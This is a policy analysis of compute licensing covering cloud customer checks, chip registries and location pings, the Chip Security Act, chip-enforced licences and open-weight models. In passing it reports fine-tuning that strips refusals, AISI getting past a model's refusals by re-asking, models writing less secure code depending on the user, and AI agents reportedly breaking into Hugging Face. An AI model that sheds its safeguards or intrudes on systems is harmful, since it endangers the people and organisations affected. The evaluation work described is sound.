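A developer can also disguise a training run by changing how it behaves, though this usually slows the run. For a valuable enough model, the developer might well accept the delay. Billing records are much harder to falsify, so they are a sounder basis for a licence, and classification can help decide whom to question.

Cutting off a customer is technically simple, and providers already do it. They can't yet block a particular model without looking at the customer's data.

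Some of the largest owners of compute, such as Google and Meta, train their own models, so they have no customer to check. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to internal use. They also want more outside scrutiny where the provider and the developer are the same company or close partners, since both would gain from a false report. Compute providers might need licences too, and could lose access to new chips if they broke the rules. Licensing backed by that penalty is the part of the proposal most likely to bring in a provider that would rather stay unregistered.

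### The customer-identification rule of 2024

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have introduced part of this. As Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* (2024) explains, the rule would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, make sure their foreign resellers did the same, and report certain transactions involving large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The Secretary of Commerce could have granted exemptions and restricted customers from particular countries, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024).

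The department took comments until April 2024 but doesn't appear to have finished the rule. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy, lists it as proposed and not enacted. The rule's duty to report AI training came from Executive Order 14110, which President Trump has since revoked. Its duty to identify customers came from an order Trump signed in January 2021, so his administration could still complete that part.

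The proposal was too broad because it covered every foreign customer, however small. Heim and colleagues note that critics thought this would harm privacy without stopping hackers. It was also too narrow because it required no checks on American customers, so an unapproved developer in Texas would not have been checked.

But the proposal would have covered Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States, which the November 2026 rule leaves out. Cloud providers would have recorded those customers' identities, and the government would have learnt of any training run above 10^26 FLOP. The proposal wouldn't have created a general power to stop a foreign customer from training a model, so it would have been much more useful for monitoring who uses large amounts of compute than for restricting their access.

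### Customer checks as a condition of buying chips

BIS has since used chip sales to impose customer checks on the buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. Before then, BIS presumed that it would refuse licences to export chips like Nvidia's H200 to China. It now considers them case by case if the exporter meets certain conditions. Several of these concern remote access:

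- The exporter must send BIS a description of how the Chinese buyer will screen its customers. Military and intelligence users, weapons programmes and companies on the Entity List must not be able to use the chips remotely.
- The exporter must list every intended remote user from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.
- If the buyer rents out compute, the exporter must verify that it won't pass models trained on the chips to anyone whom the licence doesn't name, unless BIS agrees.

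An independent American laboratory must also test a sample of the chips before shipment, so that an exporter can't send more powerful ones than it described.

Egan and Heim would have checked only customers near the threshold, but this condition has no minimum, so even a Chinese university that rents eight of the chips belongs on the list. But the exporter depends on the Chinese buyer for most of this information, and the buyer loses income whenever it turns a customer away. BIS promises to confirm the certifications routinely by any method it considers appropriate, though it has so few officials abroad that it may have to rely heavily on paperwork.

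The official estimate of the extra work is oddly low. BIS expected 100 additional applications a year and 28.3 hours of extra work, or 17 minutes per application. That can hardly include the customer checks, since tracing the owners of a single remote user could easily take longer.

The condition now applies to few new sales. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under these licences. The November 2026 rule extends the same approach to data centres outside China by requiring their suppliers to obtain the results of the data centres' customer checks.

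### Keeping track of the chips

Customer checks don't help if the provider is itself a smuggler or if the regulator has never heard of it, but a government can look for the chips instead.

One way is a chip registry, which Heim and colleagues suggest as a check on providers. Sellers would report each sale or transfer of an advanced chip, and the regulator could routinely compare what a company had bought with what inspectors found in its data centres. The public evidence against Megaspeed comes from a similar comparison of the chips it had imported with those Nvidia had catalogued at its sites.

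A registry of first sales of advanced AI chips would be cheap, because a few companies sell nearly all the chips. Later sales are harder to record, since a smuggler won't report them. But the regulator could still look up the last owner who did report and ask where the chips went.

The US briefly required something similar for clusters. Heim and colleagues explain that Executive Order 14110 required companies to report the location of any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s using 16-bit numbers. A cluster half that size could have performed 10^26 FLOP in two months without anyone having to report it.

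In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Each figure would provide a check on the other. A site that declares 10,000 H100s should draw about 7 megawatts when they are all busy, before cooling. If it never draws more than 4, some of the chips are idle or somewhere else. Comparing the figures could help explain the servers that appear in China's import records but not in Malaysia's export records. Neither figure would show who was renting the chips that stayed in Malaysia.

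A chip can also help to prove where it is. In ping-based location verification, a trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far away it can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,000 kilometres. A chip in Hong Kong would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, about 2,600 kilometres away.

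A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip has been moved, because networks are often congested. The regulator therefore needs trusted servers near where the chips are supposed to be. A chip that stops replying may be broken, switched off or in China, but inspectors would at least know which site to visit.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require safeguards of this kind for advanced chips abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Eastland reports that on 3 December the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law, though it had not as of early December.

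Accounts differ on what the Chip Security Act would require. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relays a congressional press release, describes location verification as mandatory. ZDNet Korea reports that the committee's version does not force companies to install location tracking or remote shutdown, and that existing security practices can count toward compliance.

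Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the March version of the bill, under which the Commerce Department must require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden country. The options include location pings and periodic inspections. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds a third option, in which companies attest where their chips are.

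The Act could therefore be strict or very weak, depending on what the department chooses. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that owners can prepare for inspections if they know when to expect them. The Supermicro case supports this concern, since prosecutors allege that a conspirator deceived an officer who came to inspect the servers. Attestations would be even weaker, because a smuggler could sign a false one. Under the March version, the department would have a year to impose the requirement, and the Secretary could waive parts of it to protect American competitiveness.

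The chip industry's main trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". However, Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that representatives of Nvidia, which belongs to the group, had privately assured him the company could meet them. Nvidia then announced on 30 November that it would require neoclouds (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where processors are for US government audits. This makes it hard to argue that tracking is impossible, although cooperative customers are easier to track than deceptive ones.

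Location checks would make smuggling harder but do almost nothing about renting, because a chip in Johor is where it should be whether a Malaysian hospital or ByteDance is using it. The defence bill is also due to include the AI Overwatch Act, which Eastland says contains provisions against Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. If it passes, it may settle some of the doubts about BIS's authority over compute providers.

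### Licences that the chip enforces

Location verification can expose an unlicensed provider but doesn't stop its chips from running. Some researchers propose chips that work at full speed only with a valid licence.

In a typical design, the manufacturer gives each chip its own identity and a built-in way to recognise the regulator's signature. The regulator signs a licence that lets that one chip perform a certain number of operations. The chip counts down, and when the count reaches zero, it stops or slows until the owner loads a new licence. A licence is only a small file, so the chip doesn't have to be online. With a licence for 10^21 operations, an H100 could work for about 29 days at 40 percent utilisation, so a smuggled chip would be useful for a month at most.

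Requiring new licences for chips, wherever the chips are, would reach providers that never registered. It would also let a regulator limit the total compute that someone uses, which an export licence can't do.

Many of the necessary technical components already exist. Heim and colleagues note that the H100 and some server processors from AMD and Intel contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area that lets an outsider verify which software is running. In 2023 Intel began selling server processors with some features locked until the customer paid for them. Nvidia's software for sharing a graphics chip among several virtual computers slows down if it can't find a valid licence.

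But those restrictions only have to protect ordinary sales, and even simple ones can fail. In 2021 Nvidia limited how fast some of its gaming cards could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks it accidentally released software that removed the limit from one model, and by the following year miners had tools that restored full speed on most of the others. A government or a large AI developer could spend far more on breaking a limit than the miners did.

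Researchers are still working out how to build a chip lock that withstands an owner with a good laboratory and plenty of time. No AI chip on sale is publicly known to enforce an expiring licence to compute, and the March version of the Chip Security Act would not require chips to do so. Whoever signs the licences would also have to protect the signing key, because a thief who copied it could license any smuggled chip.

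Chips already sold would stay outside the scheme because they have no such counter. A software update might add a weaker version to some of them, but the owner would have to install it, and a smuggler wouldn't. Buyers might also stock up on the old chips if a government announced the change in advance.

According to Epoch AI, the world had roughly 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If total compute doubled every year after the first licensed chips went on sale, the older chips would make up half of the total after one year and a sixteenth after four. This decline might be enough for a government that only wants to keep unlicensed developers well behind the frontier, but it would do little to help one that wants to prevent anyone from gaining a particular AI capability. The older chips that still worked could perform as many operations as before.

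### Small clouds and marketplaces

The largest cloud companies have lawyers and compliance departments, which small providers often lack. Some marketplaces rent out chips they don't own by connecting customers with gamers, former cryptocurrency miners and small data centres that have spare capacity.

Most figures for how much compute these marketplaces have come from their operators, so the true amount is hard to establish. Salad, which rents out gamers' idle graphics cards, has advertised about 60,000 active cards a day. If each has between a tenth and a third of an H100's capacity, the range MIRI gives for most home computers, they equal 6,000 to 20,000 H100s. But advertised numbers can be far too high. In 2024, people registered large numbers of non-existent graphics cards with another marketplace, io.net, hoping to collect rewards.

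In theory, 6,000 to 20,000 H100s could perform 10^25 FLOP in two to seven weeks. Gamers' graphics cards couldn't do this in practice, because home internet connections are slow and each card has little memory.

The models people have already trained over the internet are a better guide. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on chips that contributors provided on three continents. The run used at most 112 H100s at a time and about 6 × 10^22 FLOP in total, less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold. Distributed runs have since grown. Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters, compared with INTELLECT-1's 10 billion. For now, these marketplaces are a minor problem for a rule at 10^26 FLOP, but they could become a serious one for a rule at 10^24.

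The threshold for investigating customers mostly determines whether a marketplace operator can carry out the duty. The operator usually takes the customer's payment, so it can automatically count the chip-hours each account has bought. If it had to investigate only customers approaching the compute used to train GPT-4, it might never have to investigate anyone.

A limit of 16 H100s would create more work. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip per hour, a customer who rents 16 H100s all year pays about $350,000, which can easily cover a check of who owns the company. But an identity check could cost more than the dollar or two a student pays to rent one gaming card for an evening. A sensible rule would require the operator to track every customer's use and check only the customers who exceed a certain amount.

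The law should put this duty on the operator, not on the people who own the chips, because a gamer can't investigate a company in another country and a regulator can't supervise 60,000 gamers. The owners would then be much like the shops that act as agents for Western Union. An operator would still miss a customer who used several accounts or several marketplaces, so it would need to join the same information exchange as the large cloud providers.

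Some marketplaces run on a blockchain, where buyers and sellers deal through software and pay in cryptocurrency, and there may be no company that approves customers. A regulator could still pursue whoever runs the website that most people use, and a chip registry would show who had bought the H100s on offer. Gaming cards would not be in the registry because shops sell millions of them, so a government worried about small amounts of compute would have no good way to cover those cards.

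### Privacy

AI developers guard their code and data, and many wouldn't want a government to know they were preparing a large training run. Egan and Heim say a provider can apply a compute threshold using the billing information it already has. Heim and colleagues propose that the provider often keep the records itself, sharing them only if it suspects a violation or the authorities have a legal right to them. They add that most of this information would concern companies, and that privacy law mainly protects individuals.

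This is a good reply if only a few dozen companies reach the threshold. With a threshold of 16 chips, providers would have to keep identity records on students and independent researchers, which would make the privacy objection much stronger.

Foreign customers also have reason to worry because American providers must obey American surveillance orders. According to Heim and colleagues, the US government used one surveillance law in 2022 to order Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts. European courts have twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers report customers from allied countries to those countries' own governments, which would share some of the information with the US government. That might satisfy Germany or Japan, but it requires a separate agreement with each ally.

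### Cost to small firms

Customer checks in banking are expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion complying with financial crime rules in 2022. The Treasury bureau that administers those rules had a proposed budget of $229 million for 2024.

Checks on compute customers would cost far less than banks' checks on theirs, because banks have millions of customers and only a few companies train the largest models. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of $50 million for training GPT-4. If an exceptionally thorough check cost $100,000, it would add 0.2 percent to that figure. The fixed costs would be harder for a small provider to cover, because it would need legal advice and a reporting system even if it had only one large customer.

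If small providers were exempt, customers who wanted to avoid the checks would go to them. The threshold should therefore depend on how much compute the customer uses, not on the size of the provider. A small cloud with only small customers would have little to do, and one that rented 5,000 chips to a single developer could afford to identify that developer.

### Concentration of power

Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out compute and have close ties to leading AI developers or develop models themselves. If they had to vet their customers, they could learn about competitors' plans and delay them with repeated questions. The checks could also drive smaller cloud providers out of business, which would give the large ones even more power.

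Heim and colleagues would limit this with formal rules on when a provider may refuse compute, an appeals process, and enough independence between providers and developers. Requiring developers to hold licences, like the permits for gun buyers, would also give providers less discretion.

That moves the power to the government, which could also abuse it. If chips enforce the licences, whoever signs the licences could shut down data centres in another country during a trade dispute. Foreign buyers would know this, and some would probably choose Huawei's chips if they could get enough of them. One remedy is to divide the signing key among, say, five governments and require any three of them to approve each licence. No single government could then switch off another's chips, but all five would first have to agree on who should get a licence.

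## Can a compute licence reach models that anyone can download?

A compute licence can control who trains a model. But once a developer publishes the trained parameters, known as weights, anyone with fairly modest hardware can run the model or train it further. Other exemptions let someone use a certain amount of compute without a licence, whereas open weights let people skip the initial training, which takes nearly all of the compute.

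Publishing weights is also irreversible. A company that keeps its model closed runs it on servers it controls, so it can watch for misuse, ban users or withdraw the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that developers lose these options permanently when they release the weights. A regulator could revoke the developer's licence afterwards, but that wouldn't recover the copies people had already downloaded.

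### Training, adapting and running one model

GLM-5, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in February 2026, is a convenient example because its technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), gives its size. It has 744 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion of them (the "active" parameters) for each token, which is a word or part of a word. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, and running the model takes two.

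The table assumes 28 trillion tokens of training data and H100s at 40 percent utilisation for training and fine-tuning. It assumes 5 percent utilisation for running the model, because chips generating text spend most of their time fetching parameters from memory.

| Task | Tokens | FLOP | Chips | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train GLM-5 | 28 trillion | 6.7 × 10^24 | 2,000 H100s | 98 days |
| Fine-tune it | 1 billion | 2.4 × 10^20 | 16 H100s | 11 hours |
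| Run it | 100 million | 8 × 10^18 | 8 H100s | 6 hours |

Memory mostly determines how many chips the last two tasks need. At four bits per parameter, GLM-5 takes up 372 gigabytes, which fits on one server with eight H100s. Fine-tuning at eight bits needs two such servers if the user leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. Updating every parameter would take the memory of roughly 150 H100s.

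At $2.50 per chip per hour, the fine-tuning would cost about $420. Real projects cost more because some attempts fail. A billion tokens may also be too few to teach a model a new subject, though they are plenty for teaching it to stop refusing requests.

Even the strictest limits on compute would allow this fine-tuning job. It uses about 1/400 of the 10^23 FLOP that MIRI's draft treaty allows for further training of existing models, and its eight H100s are half the largest cluster the treaty exempts. Smaller models need even less compute. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models that fit on consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year or less.

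### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI uses its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, to measure how far open-weight models lag behind the best models of any kind. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date when no model was significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

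This test favours open models because it counts one as having caught up if it wins in at least 5 percent of comparisons on resampled data. If an open model had to score higher outright, the lag would be six months. Epoch AI also puts the average gap at 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

The true lag may be longer. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them to the public ones, and companies with closed models don't always release their best. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosts, and a host that runs a model badly makes it look weaker.

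AISI tested only cyber abilities. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, and the simulated networks had nobody defending them. In 2025 AISI had measured open models as lagging closed ones by six to ten months.

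Later results don't suggest that the gap is still closing. In October, Epoch AI put the lag in cyber abilities at six to seven months, based on the newer GLM-5.3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models in joint tests by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Two closed models had made unusually large jumps in April 2026, and AISI had warned that its earlier figures didn't predict whether open models would repeat them.

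### What the lag means for a licence

Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January and its developer guards it well. If open models stay four to seven months behind, one with a similar ability could be released for anyone to download between May and August. If the real lag is twice what the benchmarks show, the release might not come until the following March.

The lag between closed and open models already exists without a licence on frontier training. A licence would postpone the date when a dangerous ability becomes downloadable only if it also slowed the developers of open models. If it held up closed models by three months while open developers carried on independently, the lag would shrink by three months and the ability would become downloadable on the same date as without the licence. Open developers who learn from the outputs of closed models would have to wait longer,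 but nobody knows how much of their progress depends on those outputs.

Most proposed thresholds are also too high to cover developers of open models. Epoch AI estimates the training compute of Kimi K2.5 at 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 4.9 × 10^24 and DeepSeek-V3.2 at 4.2 × 10^24, all below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Kimi K2.5 scores 22 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) than the original GPT-4, which used more than three times as much compute and is above that threshold. A regulator trying to license the training of models like these would need a threshold of about 4 × 10^24, and would still have no authority over Moonshot or DeepSeek in China.

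### How rules have treated open weights

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. The model's weights and design must be public, so outsiders can find out some of this information themselves. Developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. A model loses the exemption if it is classed as a systemic risk, and the European Commission can class a model this way even if it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can then order the developer to withdraw a dangerous model, but the order does little about copies on other people's computers.

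The Act hardly affects people who adapt open models. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than about a third of the original training compute. For GLM-5, that threshold would be more than 9,000 times the compute used in the table's fine-tuning job.

The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 exempted all open weights. National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) explains that the rule would have required a licence to send a closed model's weights abroad if training had taken 10^26 operations or more. BIS would normally have approved exports to 17 close partners and refused the rest. But American export rules don't apply to published technology, so a developer that needed a licence to send its weights to one company in India could have posted them online for anyone without one.

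The rule also exempted any closed model trained with less compute than the most advanced published model. This made sense, because there is little point in restricting a model when people can download a better one. But it also meant that a single developer could loosen the rule for all the others. If someone had published a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, every closed model below that level would have been exempt too.

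Holland & Knight note that BIS's November 2026 rule removed the control on model weights. The rule still affects models indirectly, because it also requires a licence when someone uses rented chips to supply models to Chinese companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). It isn't obvious whether that covers a Singaporean developer who trains a model on rented chips and then publishes the weights, which Chinese companies could download.

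The White House has also been undecided. In early August 2026 it previewed a voluntary government review of advanced models before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the review would exempt open models, while *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials told the industry they might extend the review to open models. Just over a week later, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that the White House was preparing to include them.

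### The case for open weights

Safety researchers are among those who need open weights. AISI says some of its work requires them. With the weights, researchers can examine what happens inside a model and repeat an experiment years later on the same version, whereas the provider of a closed model can change or retire it at any time.

Outsiders can also test an open model without asking its developer. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, cites independent tests in which Chinese open models were much easier to manipulate than American ones, and several wrote less secure code depending on who the user was. A developer that wanted to hide such flaws could refuse to let outsiders test a closed model.

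Open models give users privacy and control. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone. Companies can adapt one to their own data, as Anysphere did when it built a coding model on Kimi K2.5. A congressional report described in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. In August 2026, 60 percent of American requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open models. That share may not be typical of all AI use, since OpenRouter's customers shop around.

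Compute licensing strengthens the competition argument for open weights, because if only a few companies hold licences to train large models, open weights are one of the few ways for everyone else to build on the results. An industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August argues that the United States should judge its leadership in AI by whether it builds a strong, open ecosystem, not by one frontier model. Microsoft has a commercial interest here because it rents customers the compute to run open models, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

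Restricting American releases could also backfire by sending more users to Chinese models. Uren thinks the congressional report is vague about the specific security risks of those models, and notes that the companies it questioned already take precautions.

These are strong reasons not to restrict open models in general. They are weaker for a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, because most of the benefits don't depend on publishing that model. Researchers could study it under supervision instead, although the developer or the government would then choose who could criticise it.

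### Conditions on release

A training licence could require a second approval before the developer publishes the weights. Testers would have to assume that users will remove the safeguards. AISI notes that people with the weights can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times. The tests should therefore measure what the model can do after someone has fine-tuned it to cooperate.

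The licence could also require the developer to offer the model only through its own servers at first, perhaps for six months, so that some dangers come to light while the developer can still withdraw it. Developers could make a release safer by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, which is harder to undo than training the model to refuse. Leaving material out is more promising for biology than for hacking, because a model that is good at finding and fixing bugs will usually be good at exploiting them.

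Such conditions need not mean fewer open models. The Manhattan Institute proposes giving leading American developers an antitrust exemption so they can cooperate on security, provided they commit to publishing capable models on a predictable schedule. Each model would have to pass an independent risk evaluation before release.

This is the only one of the four options that acts before the copies exist, so it offers the most protection against a dangerous model from a licensed developer. But it has no effect on people who use models that are already published or that come from developers below the threshold or abroad. The United States could reach some foreign developers by making release conditions part of its chip export licences, but not those who train on Huawei's chips or smuggled ones.

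### Duties on hosts

Two kinds of company host open models. Some, such as Hugging Face, distribute the files. Others, including Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks, charge customers to use the models, which they run on their own chips.

A law could require file distributors to remove models that fail a safety test. This would make dangerous models harder to find, but people would still share copies. In 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and it leaked onto a file-sharing network within about a week.

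Companies that run the models could do much more. They could look for signs of misuse, block dangerous requests and suspend accounts, as the developers of closed models do. This would restore much of the control the developer gave up, but only over the hosts' own customers. It wouldn't cover people who install the model on their own chips or a rented server, or the customers of foreign hosts. Uren notes that OpenRouter's billing records don't include private use, so nobody has a good estimate of how many people run the models privately.

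The duties could also push some customers beyond the licence's reach. The Manhattan Institute observes that competition among hosts drives prices towards the cost of computing, leaving little money for compliance. A customer who dislikes the checks can rent eight H100s for about $20 an hour and install GLM-5 on them. Honest customers may also have reason to leave. Researchers run confidential benchmarks through hosts that promise to keep no data, and a duty to store every request would end that service. Storing only the requests that automatic filters flag as suspicious would be a better compromise.

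### Checks on the largest users

Compute providers could instead check only customers who rent enough chips to run models on a large scale, whichever models they run. With a threshold of 1,000 H100s, the customers who had to identify themselves would be paying about $22 million a year each, so there would be few of them and the checks would add little to their costs.

A compute licence suits harms that require running models at large scale, such as flooding social networks with propaganda or running thousands of automated AI researchers. Even so, a customer just below the licensing threshold could run more than 120 copies of GLM-5 and process about 50 billion tokens a day.

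The checks would miss harms that require only one successful attempt. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. That is enough to rent eight H100s for about two days. The rule would still not cover any small customers. It would also not cover anyone who owns their chips, unless it extended to companies' use of their own data centres.

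### Defences instead of coverage

A government could also leave open models alone and use the lag to prepare for them. AISI describes the lag as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Software companies could use those models to find weaknesses in their own products. Browser makers can shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it to users, which the attacks on Firefox depended on. Companies that make DNA to order could screen their customers more carefully.

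This option leaves every user of an open model outside the licensing scheme, so it depends on whether defenders can be ready in time. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit, calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

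Both have a point, and the answer probably depends on the danger. A large software company can fix a flaw within weeks, so a lag of four to seven months is useful to it. But a hospital may keep the same equipment for a decade, and a new vaccine would usually take longer than the lag.

NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency that advises on telecommunications policy, has proposed that the government monitor the risks of open models and change its approach if those risks pass specified thresholds. This would avoid restricting harmless models on the basis of guesses. But if a published model pushes a risk past its threshold, the government can restrict only later releases.
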